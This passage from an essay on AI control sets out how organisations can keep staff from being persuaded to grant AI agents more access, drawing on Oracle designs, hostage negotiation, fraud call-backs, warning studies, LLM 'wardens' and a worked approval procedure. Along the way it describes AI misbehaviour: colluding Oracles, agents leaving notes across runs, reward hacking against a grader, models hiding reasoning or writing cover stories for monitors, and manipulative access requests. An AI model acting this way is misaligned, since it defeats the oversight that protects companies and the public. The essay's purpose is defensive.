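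"Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles" describes a low-bandwidth Oracle that can only choose from a list of answers people already consider safe. It must also be designed to maximize only its reward for the current answer. Otherwise it could give a series of answers that are harmless individually but dangerous together.

Using several Oracles can create the same problem. Suppose the designers trust any message of up to 5 bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so an answer takes 10 bits. They could ask one Oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. This is safe if they can check the first half and reward the first Oracle before they start the second. If they can judge only the complete answer, the two Oracles could each supply half of a 10-bit message that gets them both released. OpenAI's agents have already cooperated across supposedly separate runs by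 leaving each other notes.

This Oracle can only choose from the list, so it can't write a program or invent a drug. It also works badly when giving an answer can make it true, such as a forecast that a bank will fail. It can still answer some subtler questions, such as which research project deserves money. People could fund the Oracle's choice and another chosen at random, then reward the Oracle according to how much better its choice did.

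The counterfactual Oracle can write at length, but it earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Each question goes through these steps:

1. The Oracle produces an answer, *o*, predicting some quantity, *F*, such as a company's profit.
2. With a small probability, an "erasure" occurs and the system hides the answer from everyone permanently.
3. After an erasure, an automated system waits for the true value of *F* and rewards the Oracle for accuracy.
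4. Without an erasure, the Oracle shuts down with no reward, and only then do people read the answer.

The reward is *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*), where *I* is 1 if the answer is erased and 0 otherwise, and *S* scores how accurately the answer *o* predicts the outcome *F*. With a suitable score such as −(*F* − *o*)², the expected score is −Var(*F*) − (E[*F*] − *o*)², which is highest when *o* = E[*F*]. Because only erased answers count, the Oracle's best answer is what it expects to happen if nobody reads that answer. A message that manipulates its readers gets no reward, because the reward is zero whenever anyone reads it.

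Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea by training a simple neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 percent of the prediction. For a company that would have earned 6, publishing a prediction of 6 produced a profit of 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The network learned to predict almost perfectly what companies would earn if nobody saw its predictions, but those predictions were still wrong when people did see them. An Oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would do better by predicting 10.5, because publishing that number would produce a profit of 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

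A counterfactual Oracle predicts what will happen if nobody reads its answer, so its prediction may be wrong once it is published. This can be an advantage. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions they can then prevent from coming true, such as a bank failure that will happen if nobody gets a warning.

But the operator can ask only questions that an automated system can score later. To learn whether a medical treatment works, people would have to test it even when an erasure has hidden the Oracle's prediction. They also can't ask a second Oracle when an answer is erased, because the first might then predict a world in which people act on the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the AI uses for planning, so no answers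 are lost.

Neither design suits an agent that has to write and run code all day. Both assume the system pursues exactly the reward its designers defined, and the counterfactual Oracle also needs a scoring system it can't manipulate. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to satisfy a check that OpenAI's grader didn't make, so what a model treats as earning a reward can differ from what actually earns it.

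### Keeping the talker from deciding

When someone takes hostages, police usually have one person negotiate and another make the decisions. In the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Crisis Negotiations Teams*, negotiators choose their technique, but an incident commander makes all decisions about hostages, suspects and tactics. G. Wayne Fuselier, a US Air Force psychologist, gave similar advice in a 1981 FBI bulletin. He wanted negotiators willing to accept "responsibility with no authority". They were to answer a demand by promising to ask the boss, and later report with regret that the boss had said no.

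This lets a negotiator be friendly without being able to concede anything. Fuselier also kept the commander away from the conversation, in a quiet room with no more than three advisers. One of them was the leader of the negotiation team, so the person on the phone didn't brief the commander directly. A psychologist on the team listened but stayed out of the negotiations to remain objective.

The hostage-taker's case can still reach the commander through the negotiators. In *Negotiation Under Extreme Pressure*, the New York police negotiator Hugh McGowan recalls learning that his job included negotiating with his own chief, whom he calls "the most dangerous person you have to deal with". In *Negotiation Position Papers*, Dalfonzo and Romano (2003) recommend that negotiators support their briefings with short written statements of their position. An operator could use such papers to keep the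 model's rhetoric out. The employee who talks to the model would write down each factual claim it makes and how to check it, without copying the model's wording.

Police doctrine comes from experience, not controlled comparisons, but some measurements exist from banking. *Playing the devil's advocate* (Berg, 2014) analysed more than 76,000 mortgage applications at a large European bank. Loan officers dealt with the applicants and could approve safer loans themselves. Risk managers, who worked in a single city and never spoke to applicants, made the final decision on riskier loans.

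Berg compared loans on either side of the line between the two groups and found that involving a risk manager cut defaults by more than half. For example, among loans worth 90 to 100 percent of the property's value, 4.36 percent of those just inside the safer group defaulted, compared with 2.54 percent in the next, slightly riskier grade, which a risk manager had reviewed. The risk managers still accepted about 80 percent of the applications they saw.

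Distance from the applicant may explain only part of this. The bank paid loan officers for volume, while risk managers had a fixed salary and took the blame for defaults. Risk managers also gave each application a second look. Loan officers could email and phone them, so an applicant's charm could still influence them indirectly. A company that copies this arrangement should copy the incentives too, and give the decision to someone who gains nothing if the agent's project finishes early.

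### Call-backs and delays

A decider who never talks to the model still needs accurate information. An out-of-band check gets it through a channel the model doesn't control. Businesses need such checks because criminals imitate the email accounts of suppliers and colleagues to redirect payments. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, this kind of fraud cost about $3 billion in the United States in 2025.

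The FBI advises people who get a call from their bank's fraud team to hang up and call the number printed on their card, according to iDrop News' *FBI Says Cybercrime Cost Americans a Record $21 Billion in 2025*. The caller may be convincing but can't change what is on the card. Similarly, if an agent writes that the head of security has approved its request, the employee should call the head of security at a number from a directory that the agent can't edit. A supporting message from a colleague's account isn't enough, because an agent may be able to fake one.

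A familiar voice isn't enough to confirm a request. SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* warns that voice cloning has made call-backs less reliable. For a dangerous request, the head of security should also confirm in person or with a security key.

Checks take time, which is one reason to impose a delay. Since October 2024, UK banks have been able to hold a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The Financial Conduct Authority says the delay is for contacting the customer or others, such as the police, and expects it to last no longer than that requires. The UK government's *New powers for banks to combat fraudsters* adds that the extra time could "break the spell" of a fraudster.

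Extra time may not protect someone from persuasion if nobody is responsible for using it to check the claim. In 2022, the British consumer organisation Which? commissioned interviews with 20 fraud victims for *The Psychology of Scams*. One of them, Lyla, had received messages about an investment from a scammer using her sister's number. Over a week or two, she kept meaning to call her sister but was working 12-hour shifts and forgot. She sent £3,000 and learned the truth weeks later, when she saw her sister in person.

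Delay combined with a call seems to work better. By 2020, 30 US states had adopted versions of a law that lets financial advisers hold up a suspicious withdrawal from an older person's account, for up to 15 to 25 days, and contact someone the client trusts. Rice Business' *The Front Line Against Elder Financial Abuse* describes a study by Carlin, Umar and Yi, who found that these laws reduced reported abuse by 15 percent. That figure covers the delay and the contact together, so it doesn't measure the effect of delay alone. The researchers also think the laws deterred some abusers, most of whom fear exposure in a way that a model may not.

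A delay helps less if the persuasion continues. *Would I lie to you?* (2026), a warning from the Australian bank ANZ, describes criminals who work on their victims for days or weeks. An agent could likewise send reminders throughout a week's delay, so the operator should stop it from contacting the decider until the decision is made. Fuselier also saw a danger in long waits, because tired and bored police officers may act hastily just to end the incident. A fixed date for the decision and a colleague ready to take over would reduce that temptation.

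### Emergencies and learned scripts

Rigid rules can fail badly in a real emergency. Suppose an agent reports that a hospital's computers are failing and that it can repair them only with immediate network access. The employee following the sample script would refuse, and if the report is true, patients may suffer.

Police guidelines have the same problem. Strentz's chapter on crisis negotiation offers criteria for departing from the guidelines when absolutely necessary, and describes the decision as a heavy burden on command. An operator can likewise let the decider make exceptions while the employee talking to the agent keeps to the script.

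The higher the stakes of wrongly granting access, relative to those of wrongly refusing it, the surer the decider needs to be. Let *q* be the probability that the emergency is real, *L* the harm from refusing a real one and *D* the harm from granting access for a false one. Granting access does less expected harm than refusing only if *qL* > (1 − *q*)*D*. If *D* is nine times *L*, *q* has to be above 90 percent. The agent's word alone shouldn't make anyone that confident, but a phone call to the hospital might within minutes. The call may also reveal a safer solution, such as having the hospital's own engineers apply the repair that the agent has written.

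Some emergencies will leave no time even for a call, and the rule will then cause harm that a flexible operator would have prevented. This is a reason to reserve the strictest rules for access whose misuse would be far worse than a delay.

A model may also learn the script by reading the company's documents, or by trying different requests and remembering the replies. Fraudsters already do this with banks. ANZ reports that they coach customers to say they did their own research and nobody is helping them, and that some customers arrive at a branch wearing headphones so the criminal can tell them what to say. The bank's questions are easy to get past because the person answering them is under the fraudster's influence.

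Knowing about an independent check helps an agent much less. An agent that knows the employee will phone the hospital gains little unless it can influence whoever answers. Operators should therefore assume that the model has a copy of the script and look for steps that would then fail. In the sample script, the weak point is the list of eight reasons on the request form. The agent will soon learn which reason succeeds most often, so the decider should give the stated reason no weight until somebody has checked it.

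## Do training, warnings or a second AI help people resist?

Scripts, delays and second approvers can still work after a model has persuaded someone. An organisation could instead keep its procedure and try to make its staff harder to persuade by training them, warning them, or giving them a second AI that watches the conversation. In experiments, a well-worded warning or a watching AI often halves a persuader's influence, while ordinary security training has very little effect.

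### Security training

Companies have long trained staff to resist phishing emails, which impersonate someone trustworthy to get the reader to click a link or give up a password. Spotting these emails resembles reviewing an agent's requests, because the employee has to notice one bad message among many ordinary ones while doing other work.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed an eight-month trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. The hospital group randomly assigned the employees to five groups and sent each person one simulated phishing email a month. In four of the groups, anyone who clicked the link got a short lesson. The lesson was either a page to read or an interactive exercise, and its content was either general or about the email they had just fallen for. People in the control group who clicked saw only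 an error page.

The trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of email mattered far more. In a message about their Outlook password, 1.8 percent of recipients clicked, compared with 30.8 percent in one about vacation policy. An attacker who finds a better pretext therefore gains many more clicks than the training prevents. All employees also had to take a yearly security course, but how recently they had taken it made no detectable difference.

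One likely reason is that most employees paid little attention to the lessons. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 percent of them. Those who finished an interactive exercise were 19 percent less likely to click later than those who were offered one and didn't finish it. That may be because conscientious people are more likely to finish, but Ho and colleagues think the content probably helped, since finishing the reading version brought no such benefit. A company with a dozen approvers could make sure they all finish, so training might help more there than it did in this trial.

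It does show how failures accumulate. About a tenth of employees clicked in a typical month, but by the eighth month 56 percent had clicked at least once. Someone who has resisted several attempts may still fall for the next one.

### Learning the tricks in advance

Psychologists have tried a more ambitious kind of training called inoculation. They show people weakened examples of manipulation and explain how it works, so that they will recognise real manipulation later. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues ran five experiments with 11,759 people to measure how quickly the protection fades (*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, 2025).

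In one experiment, participants read a text that prepared them for a misleading petition about climate science. The text's protective effect was 0.74 standard deviations when they saw the petition immediately afterwards, 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29 days. For people who reread the text in between, the effect at 29 days was 0.48. Another experiment used an online game that teaches six general techniques of misinformation. Its effect fell from 0.78 to 0.24 after nine days, and the smaller effect could have been due to chance. Short videos about emotional language could protect people for a month. How much people remembered was a better predictor of how long the protection lasted than how motivated they were.

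The game matches an operator's situation more closely than the text does, because nobody can tell staff in advance which false claim a model will make. If the game's effect fades within days, staff would need frequent refreshers, and they might soon spend only ten seconds on each, as the hospital's employees did with their lessons.

An operator also has to keep believing true claims. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, cite a reanalysis of inoculation games in which players became more sceptical but no better at telling true from false. In their own experiment with 749 Americans, they taught one group common persuasion strategies and reminded it that a persuasive claim may still be true. Compared with people who had no teaching, this group widened the gap between its ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points on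 a seven-point scale, which may have been chance. On unfamiliar topics the gain was 0.42 points and statistically significant, and belief in true claims did not fall. This is mildly encouraging, since an operator often has to judge claims about unfamiliar code.

### Labels and warnings

Telling people that an AI wrote a message does almost nothing to reduce its influence. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for a policy. Some participants were told that an AI expert had written it, some were told that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The arguments raised support by 9.7 points on average, with no significant difference between the groups. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reviews some earlier studies in which people rated labelled arguments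 as less persuasive, but people can give an argument a low rating and still be persuaded by it. A label also wouldn't tell an operator anything new, because they already know that the agent is an AI.

Revealing what the AI is trying to do works much better than just labelling it as an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested this with 1,500 British adults, who talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no label and by 13.1 among those who saw an AI label. It rose by only 6.3 among people who also saw the chatbot's instructions, including which side it would take and that it was supposed to hide its purpose.

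An operator can't disclose a hidden aim that nobody has discovered, but a general warning may work nearly as well as disclosure. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before the conversation, some participants read a short notice that people can prompt AI models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. This notice reduced the change in political attitudes by about 46 percent. Telling people which side the AI would argue had no detectable additional effect, and their general trust in AI did not fall significantly. A reminder may also be the useful part of phishing training. Ho and colleagues cite a study in which employees who got training did no better than employees who got only an email warning them of the consequences of failing again.

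But warnings don't always work. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book to keep. When a shopping chatbot promoted a randomly selected fifth of the titles, 61.2 percent of its users chose one of them. With a warning at the start and "Sponsored" labels on the promoted books, 55.5 percent still did, a difference that could be chance. Perhaps these participants saw little reason to resist, since a promoted novel may be as enjoyable as any other, whereas people in the political experiments had an opinion to defend. An engineer deciding whether to grant a slightly wider permission may also see little reason to resist.

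Hiding the persuasion makes it harder to spot but also weaker. When Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot to conceal its intent, the share choosing a promoted book fell to 40.7 percent. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot looked for natural openings to argue against each user's position on universal basic income. After eight weeks it had moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation. Laboratory results may therefore overstate what a model can do unnoticed in everyday use. But basic income seldom comes up in ordinary chats, while an agent at work has a reason to mention its permissions every day.

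A permanent warning will probably become less effective as people get used to it, as the app-store warnings did within three weeks. One that appears only when something looks wrong might work for longer, but a person or a system has to decide when to show it.

### How a warden works

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings with 488 people who sought advice from an AI with a harmful hidden aim. After the third reply, one group saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, each manipulative reply had a small tag under it that they could open for an explanation. Their beliefs moved 3.3 points towards the AI's aim, compared with 15.3 points in the group without warnings.

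The system took its tags from the manipulative AI's own plan, which no operator could count on seeing. When Smith and colleagues asked another model to identify the tactics from the text alone, its labels hardly matched those of human annotators, who agreed only moderately with each other. The experiment also included no honest AI, so it can't show how often such tags would put people off good advice.

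Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested a design that an operator could build today. The "warden" is a second language model that follows the conversation and advises the user. Each turn goes like this:

1. The first AI, which may have a hidden aim, sends the user a message.
2. The warden reads the whole conversation so far, but not the first AI's private reasoning.
3. If the warden detects something like false urgency, guilt or an attempt to get round a procedure, it sends the user a private note. The note rates the risk as medium or high, explains the concern in two or three sentences and suggests one concrete action. Otherwise the warden stays silent.
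4. The user replies to the first AI, taking the advice or ignoring it.

The warden can't block messages or talk to the first AI, and the user makes the final decision.

In the human study, 120 people each worked through four tasks, and the AI had a hidden aim in two of them. In those two, people chose what served that aim 65.4 percent of the time without a warden and 30.4 percent with one. When the AI was honest, the warden reduced the share of people who made the right choice by 8.6 percentage points.

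In one task, which resembled a real approval request, a coding agent helping with a simple website tried to get access to the user's entire home directory. The warden cut its success by 39 points. The warden also objected when an honest agent asked for a single project folder, but users then typically offered specific files instead of refusing outright, which many operators would prefer. Its mistakes did more harm in an investment task, where it treated honest advice about expected returns as possible manipulation. In a hiring task, it reduced the AI's success by 19 points, which was not statistically significant.

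Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which language models played the users. The 14 scenarios included a sandboxed AI asking its safety operator for unrestricted internet access. In the main comparison of 9,408 runs, the warden cut the manipulative AI's success rate from 34.7 to 12.3 percent and the honest AI's by 14.8 points. Simulated users followed the warden's advice more closely than people did, so these figures don't predict how a human operator would behave.

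The simulations are more useful for comparing wardens. A warden as capable as the manipulative AI reduced that AI's success rate to 10.8 percent, and one no more capable than the weak model it was protecting reduced it to 13.5 percent. So a company might be able to guard its staff against its newest model with an older one that it trusts more. Manipulation succeeded 23 percentage points less often when the note included an explanation than when it only stated that there was a risk.

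### How a warden can fail

The warden may share the first model's errors. In the human study both were Gemini models, and the warden still caught much of the manipulation, but only the first AI had instructions to manipulate. If a model misleads people because of something in its training, a warden with similar training may fail to flag it. Using another developer's model would reduce this risk, but it would not help with a plain false statement that neither the user nor the warden can check, because the conversation may contain no sign of manipulation.

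The first model may also persuade the warden, which has to read everything it writes. The simulated users were also language models, and manipulative AIs succeeded against them in about a third of runs. The warden had an easier job because the first AI's standard instructions didn't mention the warden or give a reason to target it. A model that knew about the warden could try to persuade both the user and the warden, for instance by explaining early on why a later request would look suspicious.

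A third risk is that people trust the warden too much. Participants rated their trust in it at 3.9 out of 5, and an operator who relies on its notes may assume a request is safe when no note appears. Smith and colleagues worry about a "protective honeypot", an interface that warns people about manipulation but implicitly reassures them that they can safely keep talking. The warden also has a private channel to the person making the decision, so anyone who can alter its instructions can influence that person.

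False alarms may limit a warden's use in practice. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are manipulative and the warden performs as it did in the human study. It would prevent 3.5 wrong decisions (10 × 0.35) and cause about 85 (990 × 0.086), or 24 for each one prevented. Better instructions might improve this ratio. When Guo and colleagues taught Gemini 2.5 Flash persuasion strategies, it began to doubt true claims, but adding a reminder that a claim isn't false just because it is presented persuasively made it better at telling true from false. An operator should therefore test a warden on plenty of harmless conversations before using it.

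### Could any of these carry a high-stakes decision?

| Measure | What it reduced | Size of the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing training (Ho and colleagues) | Clicks on simulated phishing links | About 10% |
| "AI-generated" label (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Change in policy views | None |
| Disclosure of aim and instructions (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Change in policy views | 50% |
| General warning (Orchinik and Rand) | Change in political attitudes | 46% |
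| Warning and "Sponsored" labels (Salvi and colleagues) | Choice of promoted books | 9%, possibly chance |
| Tags based on the AI's own plan (Smith and colleagues) | Change in beliefs | 78% |
| Warden, human users (Wachowiak and colleagues) | Decisions that served the hidden aim | 54% |

The outcomes differ too much to rank these measures exactly, but none is enough to protect a high-stakes decision alone. With a warden, the manipulative AI still succeeded 30.4 percent of the time. If it could make two independent attempts, it would succeed at least once 52 percent of the time (1 − 0.696²), which is not far below its success rate in one attempt without a warden.

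Trained operators would presumably do better than these participants, but halving the effect of persuasion might still leave too much risk. If persuasion raises an engineer's chance of a wrong approval from 1 to 2.5 percent, as in the earlier example, halving that increase would bring the chance down to 1.75 percent. Removing the increase entirely would still leave the original 1 percent, because people also approve requests out of habit or by mistake. Even 1 percent is far too high for a decision to let a model's weights leave the company.

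For everyday decisions that the operator can reverse, a general warning takes almost no effort and seems worth having, and a warden may also be worth having if its false alarms are tolerable. The danger, which Sagan saw with extra guards, is that an organisation that feels safer takes bigger risks. A company that has trained its staff and installed a warden may decide it no longer needs a second approver.

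## What would a complete procedure look like?

A complete procedure combines several of these safeguards, so that a model that gets past one by persuasion is still constrained by the others. It also has to be quick and easy enough for busy staff to follow. The request below is hypothetical.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a company gives a model a week to find a better way to forecast floods. It works in a sandbox with no network access, using river-level readings that staff copied in beforehand. On Thursday at 2 p.m., it requests internet access until the end of the week. It writes that its copy of the readings is incomplete, that the agency publishing them will take the full dataset offline that night, and that any delay will ruin four days of work.

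The request goes to the employee on duty, who has no technical means of opening the network. The employee has the model fill in the request form. Following the script, the employee then tells the model that it will have an answer by noon tomorrow and should continue with work that doesn't need the data. Because the model called the matter urgent, the employee adds that someone will check that claim with the people affected. The employee doesn't debate whether the work would be ruined.

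The employee then writes down the model's factual claims in plain words and sends them to two approvers from different teams, neither of whom reports to the project lead. The model can't contact the approvers. Since one claim involves a deadline that night, they start at once, and each records a decision before seeing the other's.

| What the model claims | Where the approvers look | What they find |
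|---|---|---|
| The task needs these readings | The project lead's plan, saved before the run | True |
| The copy in the sandbox is incomplete | The storage system's own file records and the agency's website | True, the last two years are missing |
| The agency will take the dataset offline tonight | The agency's website and a call to its data office | False, the agency is moving it to a new address |
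| Delay will ruin the work | The saved states of the run and the project lead | False, the run can pause and resume within an hour |

The model can't edit any of these records. Rein (2026) argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that people should treat a model's transcripts, reasoning and other outputs as untrusted input, and protect the systems that record and display them as security-critical. The model's written reasoning would be especially unreliable as a record. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that insiders say the most advanced unreleased models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a "cover story" to satisfy human monitors.

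The false deadline doesn't prove a bad motive, since the notes that came with the data mention the move and the model may have misread them. The approvers don't need to settle this, because a person can fetch the data either way. They refuse internet access, and an employee downloads the missing two years on a separate computer, scans the files for malicious code and hidden instructions, and copies them into the sandbox by 5 p.m.

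Fetching won't work if the agency answers only one query at a time and the model has to see each result before choosing the next. In that case, the approvers could allow two hours of access to that one address, through a program that accepts only a river station and a year, sends queries at fixed intervals and closes the connection by itself. Some information could still get out, because anyone able to read the agency's logs would see which queries the model chose. With 4,000 stations and 20 years to choose from, each query carries at most log₂ 80,000 ≈ 16.3 bits, so a cap of 300 queries limits the total to about 4,900 bits, or roughly 600 bytes. That is far too little for a model's weights but enough for about 60 random passwords, so the company should also keep passwords out of the sandbox.

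The next day, a colleague who didn't approve the request compares the connection log with what the approvers allowed, looks for attempts to reach anything else, and confirms that any access has ended. The colleague records the false deadline with the model's earlier requests, where the approvers will see it next time. The colleague also finds out why the original copy was incomplete, since a full copy on Monday would have made the request unnecessary.

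### Where a persuasive model could still succeed

The approvers treated the project plan as independent evidence. But if the project lead wrote it with the same model's help a week earlier, the model may have influenced which data the plan lists as necessary. The agent in Anthropic's study of analysts influenced the analysts' recommendations in a similar way, through earlier choices. The saved copy proves only that nobody has changed the plan since.

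The project lead is probably the weakest point. They talk to the model all week without a script, and may come to believe that the approvers are obstructing important work. If they phone an approver to say so, the approver hears the model's case from a trusted colleague. The company can require the project lead to put any argument in writing to both approvers, but it can't stop colleagues from talking informally.

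Fetching the data by hand is also risky, because the employee now does part of what the network connection would have done. A scan would probably catch known malicious code, but it might miss a technical document that describes a flaw in the sandbox software, if the model had a plausible reason to ask for one.

A model could also make many honest, justified requests before making a dangerous one, much as Jia Tan sent useful improvements to XZ Utils before adding the back door.

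The procedure also covers only models that request access. Anthropic's August risk report included an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. A company therefore has to search regularly for agents whose access never went through the request desk.

One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Against such a model, careful approvers might add little protection, and the company would depend mostly on safeguards that nobody can be persuaded to remove, such as a network that the employee on duty can't open.

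### What it costs

Suppose the company's models make 20 such requests a day, and two approvers each spend 10 minutes on every request. That takes 20 × 2 × 10 = 400 minutes, or 6 hours 40 minutes of staff time a day, which is close to a full-time job. Yet 10 minutes is barely enough for the phone call in the example. If each approver spent 30 minutes per request, the total would be 20 hours a day.

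The company can lower this by sorting requests according to how bad the worst plausible result would be and whether anyone could undo it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a similar distinction, with separate arguments about reversible and irreversible threats from internal use. An invented day might look like this:

| Kind of request | Example | Requests | Who decides | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
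| Minor and reversible | A file from an approved site | 12 | A fixed rule | None |
| Either serious or hard to reverse | Write access to a database with good backups | 6 | One approver, 10 minutes | 1 hour |
| Both serious and hard to reverse | Internet access | 2 | Two approvers, 30 minutes each | 2 hours |

The total falls to three hours, although the most dangerous requests now get three times as much attention. Each person in the pair also sees two of these requests a day instead of 20, so they are less likely to approve them out of habit. The saving depends on the mix of requests. If eight of the 20 were both serious and hard to reverse, those eight alone would take eight hours.

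Sorting creates a new weakness the model could exploit, because a request in the wrong category gets too little scrutiny. Staff should therefore sort requests by the access requested, never by the stated reason. Internet access belongs in the last category even if the stated purpose is only to check river levels, because nobody can take back what has left the network. Staff also have to consider the new access together with the access the model already has. Someone should check a random sample of the automatic approvals each week, which adds a little work.

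### Authority to refuse, and to overrule a refusal

An approver who refuses a request may delay the project lead by a day, and the project lead will remember it. The company should have someone outside the project decide the approvers' pay and promotion, and shouldn't penalize an approver for a refusal that later turns out to have been unnecessary. Approvers who refuse everything are also a problem, because colleagues will bypass them. The company can identify these approvers by including harmless requests in its rehearsals.

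Staff also need to believe that a refusal will stand. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and reports that many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. Employees, including researchers, told her they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several felt executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. People who talk to a reporter may be more worried than their colleagues, so we can't tell from these accounts how common the fear is. But an approver who shares it may see no point in refusing a request they expect an executive to grant anyway.

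The person who notices a problem should have the authority to stop the model at once. In an OpenAI account that Rein links to, an agent reached an outside chatbot. Monitoring flagged the agent within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Whatever the reason for that delay, the company in the example could avoid a similar one by letting the first reviewer pause a run without asking anyone.

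Companies will want some way to overrule a refusal, because approvers make mistakes. But if an executive can do this alone, one person can again let a dangerous request through. Suppose two approvers wrongly grant 3.7 percent of dangerous requests, as in the earlier example with a shared cause in 30 percent of cases, and an executive wrongly overrules 5 percent of their refusals. The share of dangerous requests granted is then 0.037 + 0.963 × 0.05 = 0.085, or 8.5 percent. One approver deciding alone would grant 10 percent, so the executive has undone most of the benefit of adding a second approver.

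Under a safer rule, only two named executives acting together could overrule a refusal, and only after reading the approvers' reasons. They would put their own reasons in writing and send the board a copy. For the few irreversible actions, such as letting the weights leave the company, there might be no override, and anyone who still wanted to proceed would have to submit a new request with new evidence. These rules should apply to everyone, whatever their rank. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic recommends that the industry protect itself against insiders up to and including the chief executive. That recommendation concerns security in general, but it applies equally to an honest chief executive whom a model has convinced.

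### Rotation and rehearsals

A company can move people who work closely with a model to other duties every few weeks, so that no one spends months in conversation with it, as Blake Lemoine did with LaMDA. Many banks similarly make staff in sensitive jobs take an uninterrupted break, so that a colleague does their work and may notice something wrong.

Nobody seems to have tested whether rotation protects people from an AI's influence. Rotation also brings in newcomers, who know less about the project and may rely more on the model to explain it. The outgoing employee should therefore write the handover notes without the model's help, and the company should avoid replacing the project lead and the employee on duty in the same week.

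Rehearsals can show whether people follow the procedure when they are busy. About once a month, someone outside the approval team could submit a simulated request containing a false claim, then check whether the approvers consulted the right records and how quickly staff could cut off access. Some rehearsals should include a call from a senior manager who wants quick approval. Because staff will know that any request might be a test, they could take a real one less seriously, so the rule must be to handle both the same way.

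If approvers correctly refuse 30 simulated dangerous requests in a row in rehearsals, their true error rate could still be as high as 9.5 percent, because someone with that error rate would refuse all 30 about 5 percent of the time (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05). Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take about 300 refusals without a mistake. Rehearsals are more useful for finding specific faults, such as an outdated phone number for the person who can close the network, than for measuring error rates.

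Automatic safeguards need testing too. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier. A monthly test with a request the classifier was supposed to block might have exposed the gap much sooner.

### Outside review

People who run a procedure every day may not notice its faults, or may prefer not to report them. Most of the public evidence on whether outsiders can help comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models and has repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's risk reports.

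Outside reviewers catch mistakes. In its review of the February 2026 report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the company's models automating research was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report. It judged the report's own evidence inadequate.

In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that catastrophic risk from misaligned models was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models had limited abilities. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.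 Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A year without incidents may only mean that the models weren't yet capable of causing one, so the company would need to repeat its rehearsals and outside review whenever it adopted a much stronger model.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Reviewers in that position can find a weak argument but can't check whether approvers really make the phone calls. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication or redacted the review, although it did neither.

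That month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced new terms that gave a METR team employee-like access and specified that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

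METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that these redactions removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic made them to keep confidential information from other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the redactions. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers can see that METR partly disagreed with Anthropic, but they can't fully check which of them was right.

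Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges is right that METR can't stop Anthropic from doing anything. But a reviewer without that power can still publish an unwelcome finding, as METR has done several times, and a company that ended the arrangement after such a finding would attract attention.

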